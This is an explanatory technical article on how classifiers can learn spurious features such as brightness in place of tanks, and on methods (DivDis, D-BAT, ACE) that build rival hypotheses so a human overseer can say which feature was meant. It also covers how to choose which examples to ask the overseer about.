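# Can human overseers reliably tell a model which feature they mean?

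## Why a model would need to ask which feature was meant

A classifier is a program that learns from examples people have labelled to sort inputs into categories. The examples often fit several rules at once. Suppose someone collects photographs of tanks on bright days and photographs of empty forest on dark days. "Contains a tank" and "is a bright picture" both sort the collection perfectly, so the photographs and labels alone don't determine which rule the collector had in mind. Ordinary training amounts to guessing, but a program can instead keep both rules and ask the collector which one was meant.

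In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman of the company Aligned AI actually built this collection. They took CLIP, an image model already trained on a large stock of captioned pictures, and trained it further to tell their tanks from their forests. The resulting classifier separated the training photographs perfectly, but it had learned to do so by brightness. It did badly on new, unlabelled photographs in which tanks and brightness were less closely correlated. Among 30 pictures drawn at random, those towards the "tank" end of its ranking more often lacked a tank than contained one.

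Aligned AI's algorithm also produced a second classifier, which fitted the same labels by a different rule. To identify that rule, the three researchers looked for the new photographs on which the two classifiers disagreed most strongly. Two photographs were enough. One was in effect a bright forest, which only the brightness classifier labelled a tank, and the other was a dark tank, which only the second classifier did. Anyone who wanted to detect tanks would choose the second classifier, and it then sorted the unlabelled photographs correctly. But the people who made that choice had built the dataset themselves, so the demonstration shows that the question can be asked, though it shows little about how well a stranger would answer it.

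The story behind the experiment, about a military neural network that learned to detect the weather instead of tanks, probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects the story's many contradictory versions, tentatively traces it to a speculative question Edward Fredkin raised at a conference in the 1960s. But the same problem occurs with real data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) cites a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier trained on those images can learn to detect the drain and then do badly on untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

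### What the labels leave open

The *overseer* is the person who answers the model's questions and whose intention the model should follow. A *hypothesis* is one candidate rule that fits the training data, usually a trained classifier. The *intended feature* is the property of the input that the overseer wants the decision to depend on. A *spurious feature* is a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the overseer meant. Whether brightness is spurious in the tank photographs depends on what the overseer wants. If the overseer wanted to sort the pictures by exposure, brightness would be the intended feature and the presence of tanks would be the spurious one.

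*Source data* are the labelled examples the model trains on. *Target data* are the new, mostly unlabelled inputs for which the hypotheses give different predictions. *Underspecification* means that the training data fit two or more hypotheses equally well. The term comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020). *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports the problem in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health record analysis. Predictors with equally good test scores behaved very differently under conditions closer to real use, even when their training differed only in the random seed.

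The tank collection is an extreme case called a *complete correlation*, in which the spurious feature matches the label on every training example, so the data cannot rule it out. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a correlation between two human concepts that is exactly 1 on the source data and less than 1 on the target data.

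More photographs of the same kind would not help the model tell which feature was meant. Lee and colleagues consider every function whose average error on the source distribution is at most some small number ε. If two classifiers are each wrong on at most a fraction ε of source inputs, they can disagree on at most 2ε of them. When the two features are completely correlated, ε can be zero, and then the classifiers never disagree on source inputs. Testing on held-out source data doesn't help either, because those photographs have the same flaw. Each new photograph of a bright tank is equally likely under the hypotheses "tank" and "bright", so the odds between them stay the same no matter how many are added.

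When several features fit the training data equally well, the training method's bias decides in practice which one the model learns, typically the simplest. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for agents that pursue goals, where the data do not determine the goal and the agent learns the simplest one that fits.

More data of the same kind can be useless even when the correlation is incomplete. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes neural networks that learned from pairs of options, one marked as better. On a test that reversed the spurious correlations, accuracy was about 25% after 2,000 training pairs and still about 25% after 128,000. Adding ties, which are pairs of roughly equal value that could still differ in their spurious features, did help. With 32,000 pairs, accuracy rose to around 70% once a quarter of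 the training set consisted of ties. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar result in a simple video game called CoinRun. When the coin always lay at the far right of the level, the agent learned to run to the end, and it typically ignored a coin in the middle. Scattering the coins over just the last fifth of the level during training was enough for it to collect coins anywhere.

A developer who knows that coins and level ends occur together can separate them in the data without asking an overseer, which is a fair objection to asking at all. Training on ties, which are pairs of options judged equally good, does not even require anyone to name the spurious feature, although someone still has to judge the pairs and some of them have to differ in that feature. The case for asking is strongest when nobody foresaw the correlation, or when the data needed to separate the features are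 rare or expensive.

Labels are not the only kind of teaching with this defect. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study robots that watch a person perform a task and infer a reward function, a formula that scores how good a piece of behaviour is. Someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee and keeps the cup upright, but passes a laptop at varying distances. Perhaps the laptop does not matter, or perhaps the person had too much to think about. In the researchers' model, the probability that a person demonstrates a given movement is proportional to

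exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

where φ measures a feature of the movement, such as distance to the laptop, θ is how much the person cares about that feature, and β is how much attention they gave it while demonstrating. Only the product of β and θ appears. If attention was near zero, every value of θ fits the demonstration equally well, and more demonstrations given with the same inattention leave the robot just as ignorant.

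### The exchange

The remedy has four steps.

1. Build hypotheses. The model learns two or more rules that all fit the source data but give different answers on the target data. DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, and ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, both do this.
2. Choose a query, meaning one question for the overseer. A good query is one to which the rival hypotheses imply different answers.
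3. Get an answer.
4. Select the hypothesis that agrees best with the answers so far.

People are most likely to skip the step of building rival hypotheses. A model with a single hypothesis can ask questions too. In active learning, the field that studies which examples are worth a person's time to label, such a model often asks about the inputs it is least certain about. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Active Learning of Robust Models* why that goes wrong here. A bird classifier that has learned to recognize backgrounds instead of birds is confident that a waterbird photographed on land is a land bird, so it does not ask about the picture that would correct it.

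*Inductive ambiguity* works through the tank version. A learner that has settled on brightness might show its user images of random pixels at intermediate brightness. The user, who doesn't understand what is going on, replies that these are not tanks, and the learner concludes that a tank picture has to be quite sunny. The user's answers are all correct, but the learner has no hypothesis about tanks for them to support.

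Queries come in three main forms. In the simplest, the model asks the overseer to label an example. Lee and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on cows in grass and camels in sand. Either the animal or the background could explain the training labels, and the label of one cow in a desert would show which feature was meant. A *disagreement example* is an input like this one, on which two or more hypotheses give different answers.

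A model can instead show the overseer a highlighted region and ask whether that is the right place to look. The region usually comes from a *saliency map*, which marks the parts of an input that an attribution method credits for the model's output. Lee and colleagues tried this on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Two hypotheses gave the same label to a training image, but the map for one marked the digit and the map for the other marked the vehicle. The researchers knew they wanted the model to use the vehicle, so this one image from the source data was enough to choose between the hypotheses, even though no source label could separate them.

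The remaining form is the *concept explanation*, which presents a feature as a named property, or as a set of images or texts that share it. The overseer then judges whether the property should count. The coffee robot of Merker and colleagues does something similar when it says it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and then asks for demonstrations with that in mind.

### What a reliable answer requires

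The intended feature has to be among the model's hypotheses. If the model has trained one classifier on brightness and another on the colour of the sky, an overseer who meant neither can only choose the less bad of the two. Less obviously, a method that keeps only the rules that best fit the training data can discard the intended one. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The ink may carry some of the doctor's knowledge that the picture of the lesion lacks. If so, a rule that ignores the ink fits the training data worse than one that uses it, and the method would discard it before the overseer was asked anything.

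The overseer also has to understand how the options differ. To give a label, the overseer must be able to see the tank in the dark picture. To choose between saliency maps, they must be able to interpret the difference between the highlighted patches. To choose between concepts, they must understand what each name or set of images covers.

Finally, the overseer has to know which option is right and say so. This is trivial for tanks, harder for X-rays, and harder still for a robot's priorities, where a person may never have thought about how much the laptop matters compared with everything else.

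A study can easily test one of these conditions while supplying the others. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people choose between pairs of simulated robot movements. In some rounds, the robot first named the feature it was unsure about. After ten answers per task, it had recovered the true reward significantly better in those rounds, and people found the questions easier. But the researchers had told every participant the task's four objectives beforehand and had given the robot the correct list of features that its teaching had left open. The result is good evidence that people answer better when they know which feature the robot is unsure about, but the study did not test whether they would have known what they wanted or whether the robot would have found the right feature to ask about.

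### What the model uses and what it should use

Which feature a model is using is a question of fact, so an experimenter can build a classifier that relies on brightness and check whether people notice. But the overseer has the authority to decide which feature the model should use. If the overseer says tanks, there is no independent correct answer that could show the choice to be wrong.

User studies of explanations have mostly tested questions of fact. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 papers that measured how well people understood a model. Every measure tested whether people could predict the model's output, identify the true label, or tell when the model was wrong, all of which have correct answers. Some tests, such as one in which participants looked at explanations and picked out features to remove, come close to measuring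 whether people can tell a model which feature they mean. But a high score generally shows only that they can understand the model or do its task.

The overseer's authority has limits. Chen and colleagues distinguish emulation tasks, such as recognising objects, where human judgement defines the right label, from discovery tasks, such as detecting fake hotel reviews, where people do not know the right label either. In one collection of reviews, the word "Chicago" was an important clue, though most people would dismiss it. The word may be partly an accident of the data, because the fake reviews in that collection were all about Chicago hotels, and partly a real sign of lying, because people who invent a stay tend to leave out specific details of place. An overseer can forbid a model to use the word, just as an overseer can forbid a model that predicts reoffending to use race, but cannot decide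 whether the word really helps to predict lying.

Chen and colleagues prove that people can learn about a model from an explanation computed from the model alone, but that without some knowledge of the task they cannot learn anything about the true label beyond what the model's prediction already gives. They give the example of an alien who knows no human language and sees the word "basketball" highlighted in an article filed under sport. The alien learns that the model connects that string of symbols with that category, but learns nothing about what sport is. In their experiments, people who could not draw on prior knowledge of the task were more likely to go along with the model's prediction.

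An overseer looking at a saliency map is better placed than the alien, because the overseer has the intention that the model lacks. But the intention only helps if the overseer reads the map correctly. Someone who wants to detect tanks but mistakes a highlighted treeline for a highlighted tank will choose the wrong classifier, even though they know exactly what they want.

Labelling a disagreement example avoids that risk. The overseer labels the dark tank "tank" without needing to know that brightness was a possible rule, and the program works out which rule fits the label. But because the overseer does not learn what the rival rules were, they have little chance to object that both are wrong.

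## How a model builds the rival hypotheses

An overseer can choose between "tank" and "bright" only if the model has learned both rules. An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained on the same photographs, each from a different random starting point. It usually doesn't provide both rules, because every network learns the same one.

### Why an ordinary ensemble learns one rule

The cause is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to settle on the simplest rule that fits. To measure the effect, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a feature as simpler the fewer linear pieces its best decision boundary needs. For example, if a feature is a position on a line, one cut is enough when all the positive examples lie to the right and the negative ones to the left, but a classifier needs several cuts when the two kinds lie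 in alternating stripes.

The researchers then built data in which one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks relied on the simple feature alone. In the image version, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. When the researchers shuffled the digits between pictures, the accuracy of four standard image networks fell to about chance, but shuffling the vehicles had no effect. Changing the optimizer or the scale of the starting weights made no difference. Even when a network started out partly reliant on a complex feature, training left it wholly dependent on the simple one, provided it began no more than halfway towards a network that used only complex features.

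To test ensembles, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature unreliable, so that a classifier using it could reach only 75% accuracy, while the complex features remained perfectly predictive. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all scored 75%. Their members had learned the same boundary and made the same mistakes, so averaging could not correct them. When every feature was equally complex, though, different networks picked up different features by chance, and an ensemble of ten gained about 20 points. A plain ensemble can therefore supply rival rules when no feature is easier to learn than the rest, but brightness is much easier to learn than the shape of a tank.

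Lee and colleagues measured the consequence on Waterbirds-CC, a modified version of the standard Waterbirds image set. In the source data, every waterbird is pictured on water and every land bird on land. The target data also contain the other two combinations. *Worst-group accuracy* is the classifier's accuracy on the one of these four combinations it handles worst, usually one with a misleading background. A plain ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Using target labels to pick the better of the two networks raised the score only to 36.0%.

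### DivDis: heads with independent predictions

The methods that do better all add unlabelled target data. Lee and colleagues treat two rules as the same if they give the same label to every target input. With n target photographs and two possible labels, there are at most 2ⁿ distinct rules, and a program can compare any two by their predictions. This only works if rules based on the different features give different labels to at least one target photograph.

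DivDis trains a single network with two or more *heads*. The heads are small classifiers that share the layers below them, which turn a picture into a list of numbers. Training minimizes a sum of three penalties:

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

Here fᵢ is head i, ŷᵢ is its prediction, and the two λs weight the added penalties. CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. It is applied to the source data and makes every head fit the labels. MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. KL measures how far the proportions of labels a head predicts on the target data are from the expected proportions p(y), such as those in the source data.

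Lee and colleagues penalize mutual information between heads rather than simply rewarding disagreement, because a head that gives the opposite of another head's answer on every target input still uses the same feature. If the target data contain equal numbers of bright tanks, dark tanks, bright forests and dark forests, a brightness head and a "darkness" head disagree about every picture, but each answer determines the other, so their mutual information is one bit. Two identical brightness heads also have one bit of mutual information. A brightness head and a tank head disagree about only half of the pictures, but their mutual information is zero because neither answer helps predict the other. The penalty therefore rules out both identical and opposite heads.

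The KL term discourages a head from fitting the source data and then giving the same answer on everything new. Minimizing mutual information alone would not prevent this, because a head that labels every target photograph "tank" never varies its answer and so has zero mutual information with every other head.

On Waterbirds-CC, the better of two DivDis heads reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 34.8% for the plain ensemble. On the pictures of digits and vehicles, it exceeded 75% when the correlation was complete, while ordinary training and two methods designed to resist spurious correlations did no better than chance. On tumour slides from a hospital absent from the source data, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method.

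DivDis had a less consistent advantage on data that already contained some exceptions to the correlation. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A method called JTT, which retrains with extra weight on the examples that a first model got wrong, reached 81.1% when developers could tune it with labels for the spurious feature and 40.6% when they could not. DivDis is therefore most useful when nobody has identified the spurious feature in advance.

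These experiments used the datasets' labels to select the better head. No person answered a query, so the accuracies show what an overseer who made no mistakes could obtain from the hypotheses.

### D-BAT: a second model that contradicts the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, reach a similar design by reasoning about the worst case. Train a model h₁ in the ordinary way. Nobody can measure its error on the target data, because those data have no labels. But if the right rule is among those that fit the source data, h₁'s error cannot exceed its disagreement with the most distant rule that also fits. D-BAT therefore looks for that distant rule. It trains a second model, h₂, to fit the source labels while paying a penalty on each target input of

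−log[ p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0) ]

where p₁(1) is the probability that h₁ gives to label 1, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models disagree, treating their answers as independent draws. If both models give "tank" a probability of 0.9, that probability is 0.18 and the penalty is about 1.7. If h₂ gives "tank" a probability of only 0.1, the probability of disagreement is 0.82 and the penalty falls to about 0.2.

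Pagliardini and colleagues first tried to train both models together and found the process unstable, so D-BAT finishes training h₁ before it starts on h₂. Their example is a model that recognizes the African crowned crane by some simple feature and mistakes a porcupine for a crane. A second model that has to disagree with the first about the porcupine cannot use that feature, and may use the crane's beak and red throat pouch instead.

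D-BAT trains h₂ to oppose h₁ outright, which DivDis avoids. It relies on the source labels and the network's bias to stop h₂ from becoming a mirror image of h₁. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simplified case. If colour and shape both predict the label perfectly and h₁ uses only colour, the best h₂ uses only shape. The proof requires unlabelled data that combine the two features in ways missing from the source data.

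When colour gave away the answer during training, a model trained the ordinary way scored 12.3% on randomly coloured digits, while the better of two D-BAT models scored 90.2%. On the digit-and-vehicle pictures, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3%. The unlabelled pictures in these tests came from the same distribution as the test pictures. When the researchers instead used unlabelled pictures that joined the digits to frogs, cats and other things that were neither cars nor trucks, accuracy on cars and trucks reached only 58.0%. A similar substitution barely lowered accuracy on the coloured digits.

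### ACE: disagreement only where the heads already differ

Whether independence or total opposition is the better aim depends on how often the two features really come apart. Daniels and colleagues call this frequency the *mix rate*. For two concepts C₁ and C₂, such as "contains a tank" and "is bright", it is

r = P( C₁(x) ≠ C₂(x) )

for an input x drawn from the target data. With more than two concepts, it is the probability that at least two of them disagree.

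If half of 1,000 target photographs contain tanks, half are bright, and the mix rate r is 0.1, a perfect tank classifier and a perfect brightness classifier disagree about 100 photographs. The mutual-information penalty in DivDis reaches zero only when they disagree about 500, and the D-BAT penalty only when they disagree about all 1,000. Both penalties would therefore push the two correct classifiers towards false disagreements about ordinary photographs of bright tanks and dark forests. Daniels and colleagues prove more generally that, for two concepts, the correct pair of classifiers attains the lowest possible D-BAT penalty only if r = 1. For the mutual-information penalty, r must equal p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of target inputs that the two concepts label positive. This is 0.5 for evenly split concepts.

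ACE takes a lower bound on the mix rate from the user and requires only that much disagreement. With two heads, it works as follows.

1. For each target input, multiply the probability that head A answers "tank" by the probability that head B answers "no tank".
2. Take the inputs with the highest products, as many as the lower bound allows. With 1,000 photographs and a bound of 0.1 split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement, that means 50.
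3. Train head A to answer "tank" on these inputs and head B to answer "no tank".
4. Do the same for the opposite pair of answers, and choose the inputs afresh as training goes on.

The remaining inputs carry no such penalty, so the heads can agree on them. Small chance differences between the heads thus grow into confident disagreements. The bound starts at zero and rises during training.

Splitting the bound evenly is sometimes wrong. In the modified portraits, where gender matches hair colour in the source data, 98% of the disagreements in the target data are of one kind, because dark-haired women are much more common than blond men. For such data, ACE pools the two kinds and takes the most probable disagreements, whichever kind they are.

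Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with complete correlations, at mix rates from 0.1 to 1.0. They scored each method on how well its two heads recovered the intended and spurious features, using test labels to decide which head was which. DivDis had its best results at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, and both did worse at other rates. ACE with a bound of 0.1 outperformed the other methods at a mix rate of 0.1, but declined as the rate rose. ACE with a bound of 0.5 outperformed them at rates of 0.5 and above, but did poorly at lower rates. ACE's assumption therefore also has to match the data, but it is an explicit number that a user can change.

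A further test used the original Waterbirds data, which include some birds on the "wrong" background. Bird type and background are therefore not perfectly correlated, so these figures are not comparable with those for Waterbirds-CC.

| Method | Bird accuracy (average) | Background accuracy (average) | Bird accuracy (worst group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
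| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |

The worst-group scores of ACE and DivDis are too close to rank the two methods, since the DivDis score varied by about 8 points between runs. The background column shows a clearer difference, which matters for a model that will ask the overseer which feature they mean. A second head that tracks the background gives the overseer a clear choice between bird and background, while one that mixes the two makes the question less clear, even if the head that recognizes birds is just as good.

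D-BAT's poor results are probably partly due to tuning. Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% average accuracy on Waterbirds, using a small weight on the disagreement penalty. Daniels and colleagues chose their settings without target labels and ended up with a much larger weight. Their explanation is that D-BAT needs a first model that has learned one feature cleanly. When they trained the first model on background labels, D-BAT's average bird accuracy rose from 60.2% to 89.6%.

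All these methods are hard to tune without target labels. Lee and colleagues found that held-out source accuracy was a good guide for choosing DivDis's settings on the original Waterbirds data. Daniels and colleagues object that this should fail when the correlation is complete, and in their experiments source performance did not predict how well DivDis did on the target data. They instead choose settings by the combined loss on held-out source and target data, which tracked ACE's test accuracy almost perfectly. To find the lower bound, they suggest raising it until this loss jumps. That worked very well on the synthetic images and moderately well on realistic ones, but they had looked at the true mix rates when they set the threshold for a jump.

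### How much depends on the data and the network

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, ran their own tests of DivDis and D-BAT and confirmed that both are sensitive to the mix rate. They calculated the effect exactly for points in a square, where the intended rule separates left from right and the spurious rule separates top from bottom. At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT finds the intended rule. At 0.5, it finds the reverse of the spurious rule, which does not fit the source labels. A version of DivDis that trains its heads in sequence finds the intended rule at 0.5, but at 1 it finds a diagonal boundary halfway between the two rules.

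On the digit-and-vehicle pictures, moving away from a method's best mix rate lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, and adjusting the weight on the disagreement penalty did not restore it. The effect was much smaller on the modified portraits, where D-BAT scored 84.6% at a mix rate of 1 and 82.8% at 0.5, while the sequential DivDis scored 84.8% and 86.1%. At a mix rate of zero, where the unlabelled data never separate hair colour from gender, both methods fell to about 74%.

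The choice of network mattered at least as much. Benoit and colleagues trained both methods with ten combinations of architecture and *pretraining*, the earlier training on other images that gives a network its starting weights. On Waterbirds-CC, the best combination for DivDis gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.5% and the next best gave 49.4%. The best network without any pretraining reached only 25.0%. (The 70.5% is itself well below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported, but the two groups used different versions of the dataset, and Benoit's group switched off the random image alterations that DivDis normally applies during training.)

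No combination was best on every dataset. With a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, DivDis got its best result on a collection of office and household objects but a worst-group accuracy of only 22.7% on the birds. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of image classifiers, did not predict which network would work. A developer may have to search for the right network, and cannot identify it from the labelled data when the correlation is complete.

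Which unlabelled data works best also depends on the network. Benoit and colleagues built two sets of unlabelled pictures for the same labelled data. With the first set, D-BAT scored 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using a convolutional network, a type designed for images. With the second set, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. The two networks had learned different first rules, and D-BAT succeeded only when the unlabelled data contradicted the rule its network had learned.

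### Why more hypotheses do not help

Two hypotheses may both miss the intended feature, so a developer might build more. This worked in a toy problem where Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads to separate points on a plane with straight lines. Together, the heads covered the whole range of lines that fitted the source data.

Adding more hypotheses did not help on real images. Benoit and colleagues used the second-best network for each method and raised the number of hypotheses from two to five. On Waterbirds-CC, the best D-BAT hypothesis stayed at 57.1%, because the third, fourth and fifth models each scored about 45%. DivDis fell from 49.4% to 48.4%. DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads, possibly because its penalty averages over all pairs of heads and becomes hard to minimize.

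Few straight lines fit a set of points, but a large neural network can fit the source labels and still label the target data in almost any way. Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity alone gives little protection in such a large space of hypotheses. Their construction takes N target inputs, where N is a power of two, and produces 2N − 1 hypotheses. Any two of these disagree on at least half of the inputs, yet none is right on more than half.

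An example with four photographs shows how this can happen. There are 16 ways to label them "tank" or "no tank". Six of these labellings are wrong on exactly two photographs, and one is wrong on all four. Any two of these seven disagree on at least two photographs, so the set is as diverse as the penalty could require, yet none of the seven is more accurate than random guessing.

When two hypotheses are enough, it must be largely because the network's own bias makes the intended rule the second easiest to learn. Benoit and colleagues found evidence that DivDis and D-BAT follow this bias. They took the rules the two methods had learned, trained fresh pairs of networks on each rule's labels, and checked how often the two networks in a pair agreed about new pictures. Agreement was high, as it is for a rule that networks find natural to learn. But on Waterbirds without pretraining, these rules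 tracked something other than the birds, and their worst-group accuracies were only 25% to 29%.

### Disagreement over the wrong feature

Daniels and colleagues concede that ACE can fail in this way too. Its heads may learn to disagree using unrelated features while still fitting the source labels. Pagliardini and colleagues describe one way this can happen. Suppose all the new tank photographs come from a different camera. A second model can then learn to recognize the camera, use brightness on the old photographs, and reverse its answer on the new ones. It fits every source label and disagrees with the first model about every target picture, without learning anything about tanks. This happens when telling the two sets of photographs apart is easier than learning another feature. Daniels and colleagues suggest training the network to represent source and target data more alike, but they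 leave this for future work.

A developer could also try to collect better data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies methods that learn from labelled data gathered in several environments, such as different hospitals. If the spurious feature does not vary detectably between environments, even unlimited data may not identify the right feature. A few very different environments can help more than many similar ones. In one setting the paper analyses, the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between environments, so halving the difference quadruples the data required.

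Later work has not removed these limits. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method that overcomes simplicity bias on the digit-and-vehicle pictures with fewer assumptions about the task than earlier methods. The method became ineffective on harder tasks with more complex networks, and the diversity penalties tried instead did not appear to help language models. The paper's diagnosis is that a method needs a way to isolate structured subsets of the data on which rules can usefully differ. ACE attempts something close to this by restricting disagreement to selected examples.

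Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, apply the idea of rival hypotheses to models that adjust themselves to unlabelled data after deployment. They ran one existing method five times on blurred images with different random seeds. The quantity it minimizes ended up almost the same each time, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. They therefore keep several adjusted versions, make them differ from one another, and combine their predictions, which improved accuracy by 1 to 4 points over earlier methods. Combining makes sense when every version is an imperfect attempt at the same task, but it cannot settle whether someone meant tanks or brightness. If one version detects tanks and another detects brightness, they will disagree about a dark tank, and averaging their predictions gives an uncertain answer without showing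 which feature was meant.

### What the overseer cannot repair

Asking the overseer settles such a case only if one of the hypotheses is the intended one. Benoit and colleagues assumed a selector that always picked the best hypothesis available, and the failures above still happened. With the best unpretrained network, even an overseer who never made a mistake would have ended up with a DivDis classifier that was right on 25% of its worst group. Target labels added only 1.2 points to the plain ensemble of Lee and colleagues for the same reason. The labels were correct, but neither network had learned to recognize birds well enough for the choice between them to matter.

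The overseer's answers can at least reveal when the intended rule is missing from the hypotheses. Whenever two classifiers disagree about a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is right. If one has learned the intended rule, the overseer's labels should match its predictions almost every time. If the labels match each classifier about equally often, probably neither has learned the intended rule, and the developer needs new hypotheses more than further answers. DivDis doesn't check for this. It returns whichever head agrees with more of the labels, even if that head is wrong on nearly half of them.

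## Choosing which examples to ask about

When the intended rule is among the hypotheses, the model still has to find out which one it is, preferably using few labels from the overseer. Most target photographs don't help, because the hypotheses give them the same label. If a tank classifier and a brightness classifier disagree about one photograph in ten, an overseer who labels photographs at random will need ten labels on average to reach one that tells the two apart. A program can find such photographs without any labels by comparing the classifiers' predictions. We assume for now that every label the overseer gives is correct.

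### Ranking by disagreement

Lee and colleagues have DivDis choose between its heads as follows.

1. For each target input x, add up the distances |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| over all pairs of heads, where fᵢ(x) is the probability that head i gives to the label "tank".
2. Ask the overseer to label the m inputs with the highest totals.
3. Keep the head that gets the most of these labels right.

With two heads, the total is highest when one head gives a tank a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0. A blurred photograph to which both heads give a probability of 0.5 scores zero, even though 0.5 is the most uncertain prediction a head can make. That score is right because neither label would favor one head over the other.

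The simpler alternative is to label a random selection of target inputs. This has one practical advantage: the overseer can do the labelling before anyone has trained the heads. Lee and colleagues prove that

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. For two heads whose error rates differ by 50 percentage points, 95% confidence takes about 35 labels. If they differ by only 10 points, it takes nearly 900. The number of heads hardly matters by comparison, since going from two heads to four raises the 35 to about 41.

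On the pictures that join a digit to a vehicle, the ranking rule needed only one label to pick the better head, while random selection worked with 32. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels on most of their other datasets.

They also used the bird pictures and celebrity portraits with complete correlations to compare DivDis with two methods that learn directly from labelled target examples. One trained on the source data and the labelled examples together. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trained on the source data and then retrained only the network's last layer on the labelled examples. DivDis with 4 target labels outperformed both methods with 128.

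Clever ranking explains only part of that gap, since DivDis was also much more label-efficient than its competitors when it chose its examples at random. DivDis needs labels only to choose between two finished classifiers, while the other methods need them to train the network on a new rule. DivDis had also trained on the unlabelled target pictures, so much of its learning was done before it asked for any labels.

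### Four hypotheses and a repeated question

The ranking rule has a weakness that doesn't show up with only two heads. Suppose that in the source data every cow stands on grass in dull light, photographed at eye level, and every camel stands on sand in bright sun, photographed from above. Four classifiers fit these photographs perfectly, one using the animal, one the background, one the lighting and one the camera angle. The cow photographs have the label 1 and the camel photographs have the label 0. The classifiers make these predictions about five new pictures.

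| New photograph | Animal | Background | Lighting | Camera angle | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cow on grass, bright sun, from above | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B: camel on sand, dull light, eye level | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C: cow on sand, dull light, from above | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| D: cow on sand, bright sun, from above | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| E: cow on grass, dull light, eye level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

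Labels for A and C are enough to identify any of the four rules, because each label eliminates half of the remaining rules. An overseer who means the animal answers 1 and 1, one who means the background answers 1 and 0, one who means the lighting answers 0 and 1, and one who means the camera angle answers 0 and 0.

Labelling both A and B provides no more information than labelling A alone. Both photographs separate animal and background from lighting and camera angle, so two correct labels still leave two candidates. But A, B and C all have the same number of disagreeing pairs, so small differences in the heads' confidence determine which ranks highest. If the target data contain many photographs like A and B, and the heads are slightly more confident about those than about C, photographs with the same split could fill all 16 places on the list. The animal head and the background head would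 then both score 16 out of 16, and DivDis would have to pick one arbitrarily.

Two heads can be split in only one way, so asking about several images that split them does no harm. It even helps when the heads are imperfect, because the result on one image may be a fluke. Lee and colleagues trained four heads on collages of four small images, any one of which could explain the labels, but they reported the best head for each feature and did not test the ranking rule there. The best head for the handwritten digits was 99.4% accurate, while the best for the hardest images was 53.4% accurate, barely above chance. DivDis therefore did not produce four clean classifiers like those in the table on that task.

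### Information gain

The repetition disappears if the program chooses one question at a time and takes account of the answers so far. The standard way to do this is to measure how uncertain the program is about which hypothesis is right, and to pick the question expected to reduce that uncertainty most. The measure is *entropy*,

H = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h)

where p(h) is the current probability of hypothesis h. Four equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and a single remaining hypothesis has none. The *information gain* of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

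IG(q) = H(now) − Σₐ P(a) H(after answer a)

Photograph A leaves two hypotheses whatever the answer, so its gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Photograph D has a one-in-four chance of being labelled 1, which would leave only one hypothesis. Otherwise three remain, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits. Photograph E has no gain.

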